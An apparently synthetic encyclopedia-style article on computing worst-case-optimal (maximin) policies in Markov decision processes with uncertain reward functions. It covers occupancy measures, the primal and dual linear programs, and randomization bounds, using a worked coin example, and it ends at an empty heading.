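# Computing worst-case-optimal policies over sets of reward functions

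## One policy for several candidate reward functions

In planning with an uncertain reward function, an agent knows how the world responds to its actions but not which of a set of reward functions correctly defines doing well. It must choose a single plan for acting over many steps. A cautious approach is the maximin criterion, which selects the plan whose lowest expected total reward across the set is highest. Work on computing such plans comes mainly from operations research, automated planning and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. Researchers in these fields met the problem in settings such as robots hiding from cameras and software that has to guess what its user wants.

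### Decision processes and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. A reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to each action a in each state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In some definitions, the reward also depends on the next state, but an agent that knows the transition probabilities can replace that reward with its average over next states.

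A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action the agent can take. A history-dependent policy, the most general kind, bases these probabilities on every state the agent has visited and every action it has taken. A time-dependent policy uses only the current state and the number of steps elapsed, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Any of these policies is deterministic if it always gives one action probability 1, and randomized otherwise.

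The differences matter in practice. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a history-dependent policy may have to keep track of everything that has happened, and that a randomized policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. That would be awkward to explain in a hospital, where the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. Stationary deterministic policies are the easiest to deploy. There are finitely many of them, but there can be too many to try. Two actions in each of fifty states already give more than 10¹⁵ policies.

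The return of a policy π under a reward function r is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

V(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The expectation covers both the random transitions and the policy's own random choices. For an agent that knows r the story is short: some stationary deterministic policy does at least as well as any policy whatever, and standard algorithms find it quickly.

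### The maximin criterion

Suppose now that the agent knows only that r belongs to a candidate set R, which may be a short list of K functions or an infinite family. The maximin problem is

maximize over π the minimum over r in R of V(π, r).

A policy's worst-case return is its lowest return under any of the candidate reward functions. A maximin policy is one whose worst-case return is as high as possible.

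Most of what follows uses one small example. A fair coin sends the agent to state A or state B. The agent chooses between actions a and b in A, and has no choice in B. The run ends after one reward, so discounting has no effect. There are two candidate reward functions.

| Where the agent ends up | Reward under candidate 1 | Reward under candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State B | 3 | 0 |
| State A, action a | 0 | 4 |
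| State A, action b | 1 | 1 |

There are two deterministic policies. Always taking a earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 under candidate 1 and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 under candidate 2. Always taking b earns 2 under candidate 1 and 0.5 under candidate 2. Always taking a is safer because its worst-case return is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for b. The agent could also randomize between a and b when it reaches A, and a small linear program can find the probabilities that give the highest worst-case return.

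The minimum here applies to expected returns. The agent that always takes action a gets zero reward under candidate 2 when it lands in B and under candidate 1 when it lands in A, so every run gives zero reward under one of the candidates. Its lowest expected return is still 1.5, because the criterion averages over the coin flip before taking the minimum over candidates. It therefore does not guarantee an acceptable result in each run under each candidate.

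*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) treats the problem as a game. The paper minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards, which only flips the signs. The agent commits to a policy, and an adversary who knows that policy picks the reward function from R that gives it the lowest return. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss. With finitely many candidates, it can be written as a matrix with a row for each deterministic policy and a column for each candidate. In the example, the rows are (1.5, 2) and (2, 0.5). The adversary knows the probabilities in the agent's policy but has to choose before the coin lands and before the agent makes any random draw.

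A maximin policy guarantees the agent a return of at least the maximin value, whichever reward function in R is correct. The adversary is a way to express this guarantee and need not represent a real opponent. An agent with trustworthy probabilities for the candidates could instead average the candidates into one reward function and solve an ordinary MDP. Maximin is for an agent that has no probabilities for the candidates, or does not want to rely heavily on the ones it has.

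Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, work that dates back to 2009, object that maximin leads to conservative policies, and they prefer minimax regret. A policy's regret under a reward function r is the gap between its return and the best return any policy could get under r. Minimax regret minimizes the largest such gap over the candidate reward functions. On this view, a policy should not be penalized for a reward function under which every policy does badly.

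In the example, maximin and minimax regret choose the same policy because the best possible return is 2 under either candidate, so regret is 2 minus the return. Adding 2 to every reward under candidate 2 makes them disagree. Always taking a then gives (1.5, 4) and always taking b gives (2, 2.5). The regrets stay the same, but the maximin policy is now to take b every time, since no policy can earn more than 2 under candidate 1. Adding a constant to a single known reward function never changes which policy is best, but with several candidates, maximin depends on how high each candidate's returns are relative to the others'. This is appropriate if the candidates are rival estimates of the same sum of money. If they are different people's scores, somebody has to decide how the scales compare before maximin means much.

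### What the agent knows and what it never sees

The basic version of the problem assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities, that one reward function holds for the whole run, and that the agent never observes the rewards it earns.

When the transition probabilities are known and the policy is fixed, the return is linear in the rewards. The weight on r(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s (the occupancy measure). According to Grand-Clément, the reward-uncertain problem is well behaved because of this linearity. The return is not in general linear in the transition probabilities, and worst-case planning over uncertain transitions can be solved only under stronger assumptions.

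Requiring one reward function to hold throughout limits the adversary. Xu and Mannor drop this requirement in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, where the reward in a state may take a different value from the uncertainty set at each visit. Their computational example is a machine that costs more to run as it wears. The running cost in each condition can lie anywhere in an interval, and the operator decides when to replace the machine. Letting the adversary choose again at every visit can only lower the worst case, so a planner who uses this model when the reward is fixed tends to be too cautious.

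Some variation in the cost function is harmless, however. McMahan and colleagues point out that an opponent who draws a cost function once from a distribution is equivalent, in expectation, to one who redraws from it at every step. They imagine a guard with many cameras and a single monitor. The guard sees an intruder for the same expected time whether the monitor stays on one randomly chosen camera or switches to a random camera at each step.

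The remaining assumption, that the agent never sees its rewards, looks the strangest, particularly to readers used to reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. McMahan and colleagues call it their most limiting assumption and give two situations that justify it. The agent may be unable to observe its rewards, as when a robot cannot detect a hidden sensor, or it may observe them too late to act on them, as when the robot loses the game the moment a sensor spots it. In other situations, the assumption can rule out useful plans. A robot that could tell when it was in view might first check whether a corridor was being watched, but no plan made under this assumption will include such a check. The assumption does keep the problem solvable in polynomial time. If the agent could observe its rewards, the problem would become a partially observable MDP, a much harder problem in which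 the true cost function is a hidden state that the agent has to infer.

The assumption is more natural than it sounds when the rewards represent a person's preferences. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction" of the reinforcement learning literature. Unless performance has a simple objective measure, the environment provides no numerical measure of how pleased the user is.

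The agent must also commit to one policy without learning beforehand which candidate is correct. By contrast, *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies planners who find out which model is true shortly before they act, but can prepare only a few policies in advance. For example, a rescue team can survey a disaster area before going in, but cannot train for every possible layout. Across the paper's benchmarks, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. In the coin example, two policies would be enough for a return of 2 under either candidate.

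### Where candidate sets come from

A set of candidate reward functions arises most directly when a person has only partly specified what they want. Regan and Boutilier explain that a full specification is hard because people struggle to turn "good" and "bad" into exact numbers, the model needs a number for every action in every state, and it is easy to confuse a state's immediate reward with the value of what the state leads to. Their procedure therefore starts with upper and lower bounds on each r(s, a) and asks yes-or-no questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?". The user can answer by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble, without naming a figure. Each answer tightens one bound, and R is the set of reward functions that fit all the answers so far. The questioning can stop well before R shrinks to a single function, because quite loose bounds are often enough to identify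 a good policy.

Candidate reward functions can also come from observed behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for reward functions that would explain an expert's actions. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the feasible set as all the reward functions under which the expert's policy is optimal or, if the expert is known to be imperfect, suboptimal by an amount within stated limits. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, plan for the worst case over such a set. Their motive is AI safety. An agent with a misspecified reward may do damage in some respect its designer overlooked, and a policy that does well under every reward function consistent with the evidence is less likely to do so.

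In one example, a grid has two routes. The expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. If the expert is known to come within 25 of the best possible return, both reward functions remain possible, since 70 is only 20 short of 90. An apprenticeship learner aims to do at least as well as the expert under every candidate, so it has to copy the top route. A maximin agent takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90. It uses the expert's behavior as evidence about the reward but doesn't have to imitate it.

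Huang and colleagues also allow several experts, who may work in different environments and seem to disagree. They assume that each expert is nearly optimal for the same unknown reward function, and R contains every reward function that satisfies all the experts' constraints. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do something similar for imperfect demonstrators with declared levels of suboptimality, and they prove that the joint set can only shrink as data arrive. This helps a maximin planner, because removing candidates can never lower the worst case. If the experts have different goals, their constraints may contradict one another and leave R empty. It then makes more sense to keep each expert's reward function as a separate candidate.

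A set of reward functions inferred from behaviour also needs externally imposed limits on the size of the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which, without such limits, every policy has infinite worst-case loss relative to the best policy, so all policies tie. Worst-case return has a similar problem. Subtracting a large constant from every reward leaves the expert's policy optimal, so the feasible set contains reward functions under which every policy has an arbitrarily low return. Huang and colleagues avoid this by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features and keeping each weight between −1 and 1.

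Sometimes the planner has one estimated reward function but does not trust it to be accurate. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) is motivated by reward models trained on partly labelled data or on human feedback, and defines R as the set of all reward functions within a chosen distance of the estimate.

McMahan and colleagues started from cases in which a robot has to cross a mapped building while an opponent hides sensors in it. The robot's planner can compute what a sensor would see from any position, so each possible placement of the sensors gives one cost function, which counts the sensors watching each location. These cost functions make up the candidate set, which has little to do with preferences.

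They also give an example in which nothing is uncertain. Robots compete at a welding task before three judges, who score speed, power consumption and precision respectively. All three reward functions are correct and all three apply. Any judge can eliminate a robot with a bad mark, so only the lowest score counts, and the best policy to enter is again the one whose lowest return is highest. This is mathematically equivalent to a contest in which an adversary picks one judge after the robot's designers have committed to a policy.

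### A short history

The problem in this form goes back to the 2003 paper by McMahan and colleagues. In 2006 Xu and Mannor published a method for trading worst-case performance against performance under a best-guess reward function. Regan and Boutilier began studying the problem in 2009 through preference elicitation. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) defined the imprecise-reward MDP, which replaces the single reward function of an ordinary MDP with a bounded set of reward functions described by linear constraints. Meanwhile, most research on worst-case planning dealt with uncertain transition probabilities. In 2023 Gadot and colleagues wrote that few people had yet studied interdependent reward uncertainty with known transitions, and they suspected that uncertain transitions had received more attention because they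 were harder to handle. In November 2026 Grand-Clément published lecture notes that treat uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions within one theory and connect both to multi-objective planning, stochastic games and risk aversion. For uncertain rewards, the notes follow the model of McMahan and colleagues.

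## The linear program for a finite set of reward functions

Suppose the candidate set contains K reward functions, r₁, …, r_K. Adjusting a policy's action probabilities until the lowest of the K returns stops rising can fail to find a maximin policy, because the return can depend on products of those probabilities. For example, an agent that must choose correctly in two successive states to earn a reward, and does so with probabilities x and y, earns it with probability xy. If x and y both start at zero, changing only one of them leaves xy at zero, and the search stalls at the worst possible policy. Even for a single known reward function, Grand-Clément knows of no linear program whose variables are the action probabilities.

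The standard solution is to describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Every return is linear in these frequencies, and the maximin problem becomes a linear program, which means maximizing a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities.

### Occupancy measures

In symbols, the occupancy measure of a policy π has one entry for each state and action:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

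A visit at step t counts as γᵗ. If the run never ends, the entries add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), since the agent takes exactly one action at each step.

The return follows directly. Step t contributes γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) to the discounted sum, and the expected value of this contribution is r(s, a) times γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over all states and actions. Adding up the steps and collecting the terms that share the same r(s, a) gives

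V(π, r) = Σₛ Σₐ μ(s, a) r(s, a),

which is the inner product of μ and r, or ⟨μ, r⟩ for short. The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the rewards. A planner who has computed μ once can therefore find the policy's return under all K candidates with K inner products.

Not every list of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent cannot act in a state without getting there. It is in state s′ either because the run started there, with probability p₀(s′), or because it moved there from the state it occupied one step earlier. Counting both gives the flow constraints, one equation for each state s′:

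Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a).

The left side is the discounted number of visits to s′. The right side adds the starts in s′ to the arrivals there, with the arrivals multiplied by an extra factor γ because the agent arrives one step after it acts.

The converse also holds. As Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, explain, any nonnegative μ that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy. To recover such a policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

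π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σₐ μ(s, a).

To see why this works, let x(s) be the sum of μ(s, a) over all actions a, so that μ(s, a) = x(s) π(a | s). Substituting this into the flow constraints gives a linear system for x, with one equation and one unknown per state. The true visit counts of π satisfy the same system. For γ below 1, this system has only one solution, so x must be those visit counts and μ must be the occupancy measure of π.

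The division fails where the total is zero, which happens exactly at the states the policy never reaches. Wu and colleagues prove that the policies with occupancy measure μ are those that follow the division rule at visited states and do anything elsewhere. Grand-Clément gives every action equal probability at the unvisited states. The choice there has no effect on any return if the model is right. A planner who doubts the starting distribution or the transitions should choose sensible actions for these states by hand, because the optimization doesn't determine them.

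### Why memory adds nothing

The derivation of the flow constraints did not assume a stationary policy, so the occupancy measure of a policy that uses its whole history also satisfies them. Applying the division rule to that measure gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. The two policies therefore have equal returns under every reward function.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, illustrate this with a single state and two actions, one that continues the run and one that ends it. One policy continues twice and then stops, which it can do only by counting steps. At γ = 0.9, its discounted counts are 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for continuing and 0.81 for stopping. A stationary policy that continues with probability 1.9/2.71, or about 0.70, at every step has the same counts. The counting policy always takes three actions, whereas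 the stationary one may stop at once or go on for a long time. This difference would matter to someone who cares about the variability of outcomes, but the maximin criterion depends only on expected returns.

Proofs of the discounted result for finite models already existed when Laroche and colleagues wrote that they knew of no formal proof, only a statement in unpublished lecture notes. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits one to Borkar in 1988 and also cites a 2012 paper by Feinberg and Rothblum. Laroche and colleagues add a treatment of problems without discounting, where expected visit counts can be infinite and a history-dependent policy may have no stationary equivalent. Neither problem arises in the coin example, because every run ends after one action.

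Occupancy measures are harder to define for problems that use a long-run average instead of a discounted sum, because the fraction of time that a history-dependent policy spends in a state may not converge. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore defines a policy's occupancy measure as a set of limits, which can have more than one member.

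### The polytope and its corners

The flow constraints and the conditions μ(s, a) ≥ 0 are linear, and the entries of μ have a fixed total, so the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces and finitely many corners. A corner is a point that is not a weighted average of two other points in the region. The corners of this polytope are the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies.

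If a stationary policy randomizes between actions a and b in a state that it visits, its occupancy measure cannot be a corner. The measure is a weighted average of the measures of two other policies, which always take a and always take b in that state and otherwise match the original. The weights need not equal the probabilities of a and b. If a brings the agent back to the state more often than b does, the policy that always takes a gets a weight smaller than the probability of a. Conversely, the measure of a deterministic policy is a corner. If it were a weighted average of two other measures, neither could include an action that the policy never takes, so the division rule would give the same policy for both, and all three measures would coincide.

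Any point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. McMahan and colleagues use this fact to connect the matrix game, in which the agent draws a deterministic policy at random before the run, with stationary policies that randomize during the run. Each approach can reproduce the other's expected returns.

Averaging occupancy measures can give a different policy from averaging action probabilities, as an example from Grand-Clément's notes shows. An agent can reach a goal through state 1 if it then takes action a, or through state 2 if it then takes action b. A policy that always takes action a reaches the goal through state 1, and one that always takes action b reaches it through state 2. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state. This policy fails half the time, because it takes the wrong action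 with probability one half in whichever intermediate state it reaches. If the occupancy measures are averaged instead, the division rule assigns probability 1 to action a in state 1, because only the first policy visits that state, and likewise probability 1 to action b in state 2. The resulting policy chooses its route at random and always reaches the goal.

It follows that a stationary maximin policy exists. The worst-case return is the minimum of K linear functions of μ, so it is continuous and reaches a maximum on the closed and bounded polytope of occupancy measures. The division rule converts the maximizing μ into a stationary policy. No history-dependent policy can do better, because its occupancy measure lies in the same polytope. Grand-Clément proves this for any closed and bounded candidate set, finite or not.

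A single linear function always has a maximum at some corner, so a deterministic policy is enough when the agent knows the reward function. The minimum of several linear functions may peak between corners, and the agent may then have to randomize.

### The program

The minimum in the objective is the only remaining obstacle. The usual trick is to introduce one more variable, t, and require it to be no larger than any of the K returns:

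maximize t
subject to

- t ≤ Σₛ Σₐ μ(s, a) rₖ(s, a), for every candidate k = 1, …, K
- Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a), for every state s′
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state s and action a.

No other constraint bounds t from above, so for any given μ the largest feasible t is the lowest of the K returns. Choosing t and μ together to maximize t therefore maximizes the worst-case return. The optimal t is the maximin value, and the division rule converts the optimal μ into a maximin policy.

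With |S| states and |A| actions, the program has |S||A| + 1 variables, |S| equations and K inequalities, one for each candidate reward function, besides the sign conditions. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 5 candidates, that is 10,001 variables and 1,005 constraints, which ordinary software can easily handle. The matrix game for the same problem would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, one for each deterministic policy. Standard methods solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size, and models with too many states for these methods can use faster solvers that exploit the structure of the problem.

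Grand-Clément traces the linear programming treatment of ordinary discounted MDPs to d'Epenoux in 1960. McMahan and colleagues extended it to an adversary with a finite list of cost functions. Their program minimizes a variable that must be at least as large as the cost under every function in the list, and it has no discounting because the robot's run ends at a goal. Huang and colleagues use a similar program for rewards built from features, with the expected discounted totals of the features as variables. It needs a constraint for every reward function consistent with the expert's behaviour, and there are infinitely many of these, so the program cannot be written out in full.

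The starting distribution p₀ appears in the flow constraints, so the program finds a policy for that starting distribution. When the reward function is known, some policy is optimal from every starting state, but with several candidate reward functions, there may be no policy that is worst-case optimal from every starting state.

### The dual program and the worst-case weights

Every linear program has a companion, its dual, which looks for the tightest upper bound on the optimal value. Here the bounds have a simple meaning. Choose nonnegative weights w₁, …, w_K that add up to 1, and average the candidates into one reward function,

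r̄(s, a) = Σₖ wₖ rₖ(s, a).

The minimum of K numbers is at most their weighted average, so a policy's worst-case return is at most its return under r̄, which is at most the best return any policy can get under r̄. Any choice of weights therefore gives an upper bound on the maximin value, and computing the bound only requires solving an ordinary MDP. The dual program minimizes this bound over the weights.

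To write it as a linear program, introduce a value v(s) for each state:

minimize Σₛ p₀(s) v(s)
subject to

- v(s) ≥ Σₖ wₖ rₖ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), for every state s and action a
- w₁ + … + w_K = 1, and wₖ ≥ 0 for every k.

For fixed weights, this is the classic linear program for an MDP with reward function r̄. The constraints require v(s) to be at least what the agent can get by taking any action a and then collecting the value of the next state. Minimization lowers v to the optimal value function, at least at the states that matter for the starting distribution. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) derives the dual in full by putting the original program into standard matrix form. The dual has |S| + K variables, with one v(s) for each flow constraint and one wₖ for each candidate's inequality.

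A short calculation shows how the two programs fit together. Take any t and μ that satisfy the constraints of the original program (the primal) and any v and w that satisfy those of the dual. Then

t ≤ Σₖ wₖ ⟨μ, rₖ⟩ = ⟨μ, r̄⟩ ≤ Σₛ Σₐ μ(s, a) [v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)] = Σₛ p₀(s) v(s).

The first inequality averages the K constraints on t. The second multiplies the dual's constraints on v by the nonnegative numbers μ(s, a). The final equality collects the terms for each state and applies the flow constraints. Therefore, no feasible t can exceed any feasible value of the dual objective.

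Both programs have feasible solutions, since any policy gives one for the primal and any weights give one for the dual. By strong duality for linear programs, the lowest upper bound therefore equals the maximin value. A planner can use a dual solution to certify that a policy is optimal without comparing it with any other policy.

In the game described by McMahan and colleagues, the optimal w is the adversary's best mixed strategy, and v gives the expected cost or reward from each state onward when the agent plays optimally against it. The weights in w describe the mixture of candidates for which the best achievable performance is worst, rather than estimating how likely each candidate is to be correct.

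The order of play matters only if the adversary cannot mix. In the coin example, the agent can always get 2 if the adversary has to name a single candidate before the agent chooses a policy. If the adversary can commit to a mixture, the agent gets only the maximin value, as if it had moved first. When the agent does move first, letting the adversary mix does not hurt the agent, because some single candidate is at least as damaging to a fixed policy as any mixture.

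At an optimal pair of solutions, both inequalities in the calculation above must be equalities. The conditions that this imposes go by the name of complementary slackness:

- If candidate k has positive weight, the maximin policy's return under rₖ is exactly the maximin value.
- If the maximin policy takes action a in a state it visits, then a is an optimal action there under the mixed reward function r̄.

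The first condition explains why maximin policies often earn equal returns under several candidates. The K returns need not all be equal, since the return under a candidate with zero weight may exceed the maximin value. The second condition means that a maximin policy can randomize only between actions that tie under r̄.

### The coin example solved

In the running example, the agent has no choice in B, so write μ(B) for its single entry there. The coin is fair and each run has only one action, so the flow constraints are simply

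μ(B) = 1/2 and μ(A, a) + μ(A, b) = 1/2.

The constraints on t are

t ≤ 3 μ(B) + μ(A, b) under candidate 1, and
t ≤ 4 μ(A, a) + μ(A, b) under candidate 2.

Let p be the probability of taking a in state A. Then μ(A, a) = p/2 and μ(A, b) = (1 − p)/2, and the two returns are 2 − p/2 and 1/2 + 3p/2. Raising p lowers the return under candidate 1 and raises it under candidate 2, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. This gives 2p = 3/2, or p = 3/4, and both returns are then 13/8, or 1.625. The best deterministic policy, always taking a, guarantees only 1.5.

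For the dual, let w be the weight on candidate 1. The constraints are

v(B) ≥ 3w, v(A) ≥ 4(1 − w) and v(A) ≥ 1,

where the last two come from actions a and b. The smallest values that satisfy them make the objective

3w/2 + (1/2) max{4(1 − w), 1}.

When w is below 3/4, action a is better than b, and the objective is 2 − w/2, which falls as w rises. When w is above 3/4, b is better, and the objective is 1/2 + 3w/2, which rises with w. The minimum is therefore at w = 3/4, so the worst-case weights are (3/4, 1/4). At these weights, v(B) = 9/4 and v(A) = 1, and the dual value is 9/8 + 1/2 = 13/8, the same as the primal value.

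| State and action | Occupancy μ | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Mixed reward, weights (3/4, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1/2 | 3 | 0 | 9/4 |
| A, action a | 3/8 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| A, action b | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Return ⟨μ, r⟩ | | 13/8 | 13/8 | 13/8 |

This example shows both forms of complementary slackness. Both candidates have positive weight, and both returns equal 13/8. The policy uses both actions in A, and they tie under the mixed reward function. The bound function is V-shaped in this example because each deterministic policy contributes one straight line. Park and colleagues prove that, in general, the best return under r̄ is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights, so a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

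### What the weights are good for

The worst-case weights also measure how sensitive the maximin value is to each candidate's returns. If a small amount ε is added to every return under candidate k, the maximin value rises by wₖε, provided the weights are unique. In the coin example, adding ε to candidate 1's rewards moves the crossing point to p = 3/4 + ε/2 and raises the value to 13/8 + 3ε/4. A designer with time to check only one candidate more carefully might reasonably choose the one with the largest weight.

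Adding 2 to every reward under candidate 2 switched the maximin policy to b because it changed the worst-case weights. Candidate 2 then gives the higher return for every p, so the weights become (1, 0) and the agent plans as though candidate 1 were certain, even though candidate 2 is still possible.

Large candidate sets can also shrink in this way. In the laser-tag map that McMahan and colleagues used, an opponent could put a sensor in any of 4 places, facing any of 8 directions, for 32 candidates in total. Four of these received weights of 0.18, 0.42, 0.11 and 0.28, and the other 28 shared about 0.01. By complementary slackness, each of the four sensors would see the robot for the same expected time, and no other placement would see it for longer.

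### Recovering a policy from the dual

Solving the smaller-looking dual and then running a standard MDP solver on the mixed reward function r̄ gives the right maximin value but can give a bad policy. McMahan and colleagues warn that a best response to the worst-case weights is not necessarily a maximin policy. In the coin example, a solver that broke the tie in favour of b would return a policy with a worst-case return of 0.5.

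Park and colleagues give a starker example. An agent stays in one state forever and chooses among three actions with reward pairs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The worst-case weights are (1/2, 1/2), under which the first two actions tie for best with a mixed reward of 3/2, so the weights identify which actions to take but not how often to take each. Always taking either one gives a worst-case return of zero, while always taking the third guarantees 1/(1 − γ), although it is not a best response to the weights. The maximin policy takes each of the first two actions half the time and guarantees 3/(2(1 − γ)).

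Choosing actions by the program's value function can also give a suboptimal policy. The dual objective weights each v(s) by p₀(s), so it may not penalize an inflated value at a state where the run never starts. Grand-Clément gives an example with a single known reward function and γ = 1/2. From the start, one action leads to a state with value 1 and the other to a state with value 1/2, so the optimal return is 1/2. The program can raise the second state's value to 1 without changing the objective or violating a constraint. The two actions then look equally good, but an agent that picks the second gets a return of only 1/4.

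Reading the policy from the primal variables μ avoids both problems, and most linear programming software reports the primal and dual solutions together. Park and colleagues needed a different solution because they wanted a method that learns without a model and so does not construct the primal. They add a small bonus for randomness to the objective, equal to α times the entropy of the policy's choice in each state. The dual solution then determines the policy uniquely. In the coin example, a small α shifts candidate 1's weight from 3/4 to 3/4 − (α ln 3)/4. This makes action a slightly better than b under the mixed rewards, by just enough for the entropy-regularized policy to choose it three times as often.

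## Why the best worst-case policy may have to randomize

An agent that knows its reward function can do as well with a deterministic policy as with a randomized one, but with two candidate reward functions, using a deterministic policy can reduce its guaranteed return to 0. In an example from Grand-Clément with one state and two actions, candidate 1 gives a reward of 1 each time the agent takes the first action and 0 for the second, and candidate 2 does the reverse. An agent that always takes the same action receives no reward under one of the candidates, so its worst-case return is 0. If it takes the first action with probability x at every step, its expected returns under the two candidates are x/(1 − γ) and (1 − x)/(1 − γ). The lower of these is highest at x = 1/2, where both equal 1/(2(1 − γ)), half of what the agent could get if it knew which candidate was correct.

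Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, give a similar example in a model where an adversary can lower a limited number of rewards, and point out that the best randomized guarantee can exceed the best deterministic one by any factor. Randomizing can also help under criteria other than maximin. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, consider a wide class of criteria that penalize not knowing the probabilities. For any criterion in this class that satisfies a mild continuity condition, they can construct a problem in which some random decision is strictly better than every deterministic one.

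### Where the minimum peaks

We can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its returns under the K candidate reward functions. The returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so these points also form a polytope, and each of its corners comes from a deterministic policy. With two candidates, the policies that have the same return under a weighted reward function lie on a straight line. As this line slides outwards, the last part of the polytope it touches always includes a corner and may be a whole edge.

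The points with a worst-case return of at least t form a quadrant with its corner at (t, t). As t rises, the quadrant moves up the diagonal, and it can last touch the polytope partway along an edge. In the running example, the polytope is the segment from (1.5, 2), for always taking a, to (2, 0.5), for always taking b. The quadrant last touches it at (1.625, 1.625), a quarter of the way along.

Adding an action can remove the need to randomize. Suppose that in state A the agent can also take an action c, which gives a reward of 0.4 under candidate 1 and 3.4 under candidate 2. Always taking c gives a return of 1.7 under both candidates. Sometimes taking a instead lowers the return under candidate 1, and sometimes taking b instead lowers it under candidate 2, so the agent should take c every time.

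### How much randomization is enough

A maximin policy never needs to randomize much if there are few candidates. The proof counts the positive variables in the linear program. First, turn each inequality for t into an equation by adding a slack variable uₖ ≥ 0, the amount by which the return under candidate k exceeds t:

t + uₖ = Σₛ Σₐ μ(s, a) rₖ(s, a).

We can assume without loss of generality that the optimal t is positive, because adding the same constant to every reward under every candidate raises all returns equally.

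If a linear program of this form has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region. At a corner, the columns of coefficients for the positive variables are linearly independent, so there are at most as many positive variables as equations containing them. Suppose the policy visits n states. The flow constraints for the other states contain no positive variables, because the policy's actions never lead there. That leaves n flow constraints and K equations for the returns, so at most n + K variables are positive. One of them is t, so at most n + K − 1 entries of μ are positive. Each visited state has at least one positive entry, which leaves at most K − 1 for additional actions.

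Some maximin policy therefore uses at most K − 1 extra actions in total across the states it visits. With 5 candidates and 1,000 states, it is deterministic in at least 996. In the coarsest version of the laser-tag problem, which McMahan and colleagues solved on a grid of 54 × 45 cells with 32 possible sensor placements, the robot needs to randomize in at most 31 cells. It may need to randomize in fewer, since every candidate whose return exceeds the maximin value has a positive slack variable, which takes up one of the n + K places.

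The bound cannot be improved in general. If Grand-Clément's single state has K actions, and each earns a reward only under its own candidate, then a policy that leaves out any action has a worst-case return of 0. An optimal policy must therefore use all K actions, K − 1 more than a deterministic policy uses. For K = 2, randomizing is already necessary with one state and two actions.

Feinberg and Shwartz proved the general form of this result in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996). An agent that maximizes one return while keeping M others at or above given thresholds needs at most M extra actions. Once the maximin value is known, a maximin problem can be written this way, with the agent maximizing the return under candidate 1 while keeping the return under each of the other K − 1 candidates at or above the maximin value. Any maximin policy meets these thresholds and returns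 at least the maximin value under candidate 1. The solution must return at least as much under candidate 1, so it is also a maximin policy.

The simplex method stops at a corner, but when several solutions are optimal, some other solvers can return one between corners. The resulting policy may randomize in more states than it has to.

A planner can also express the maximin policy as a random choice among at most K deterministic policies. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) shows how to arrange the deterministic policies in a sequence where each differs from the next in only one state, though some may get zero weight. With two candidate reward functions, the agent needs at most two deterministic policies, and they need to differ in only one state. In the running example, the two policies are "always take a", with weight 3/4, and "always take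 b", with weight 1/4.

### No single reward function picks out the mixture

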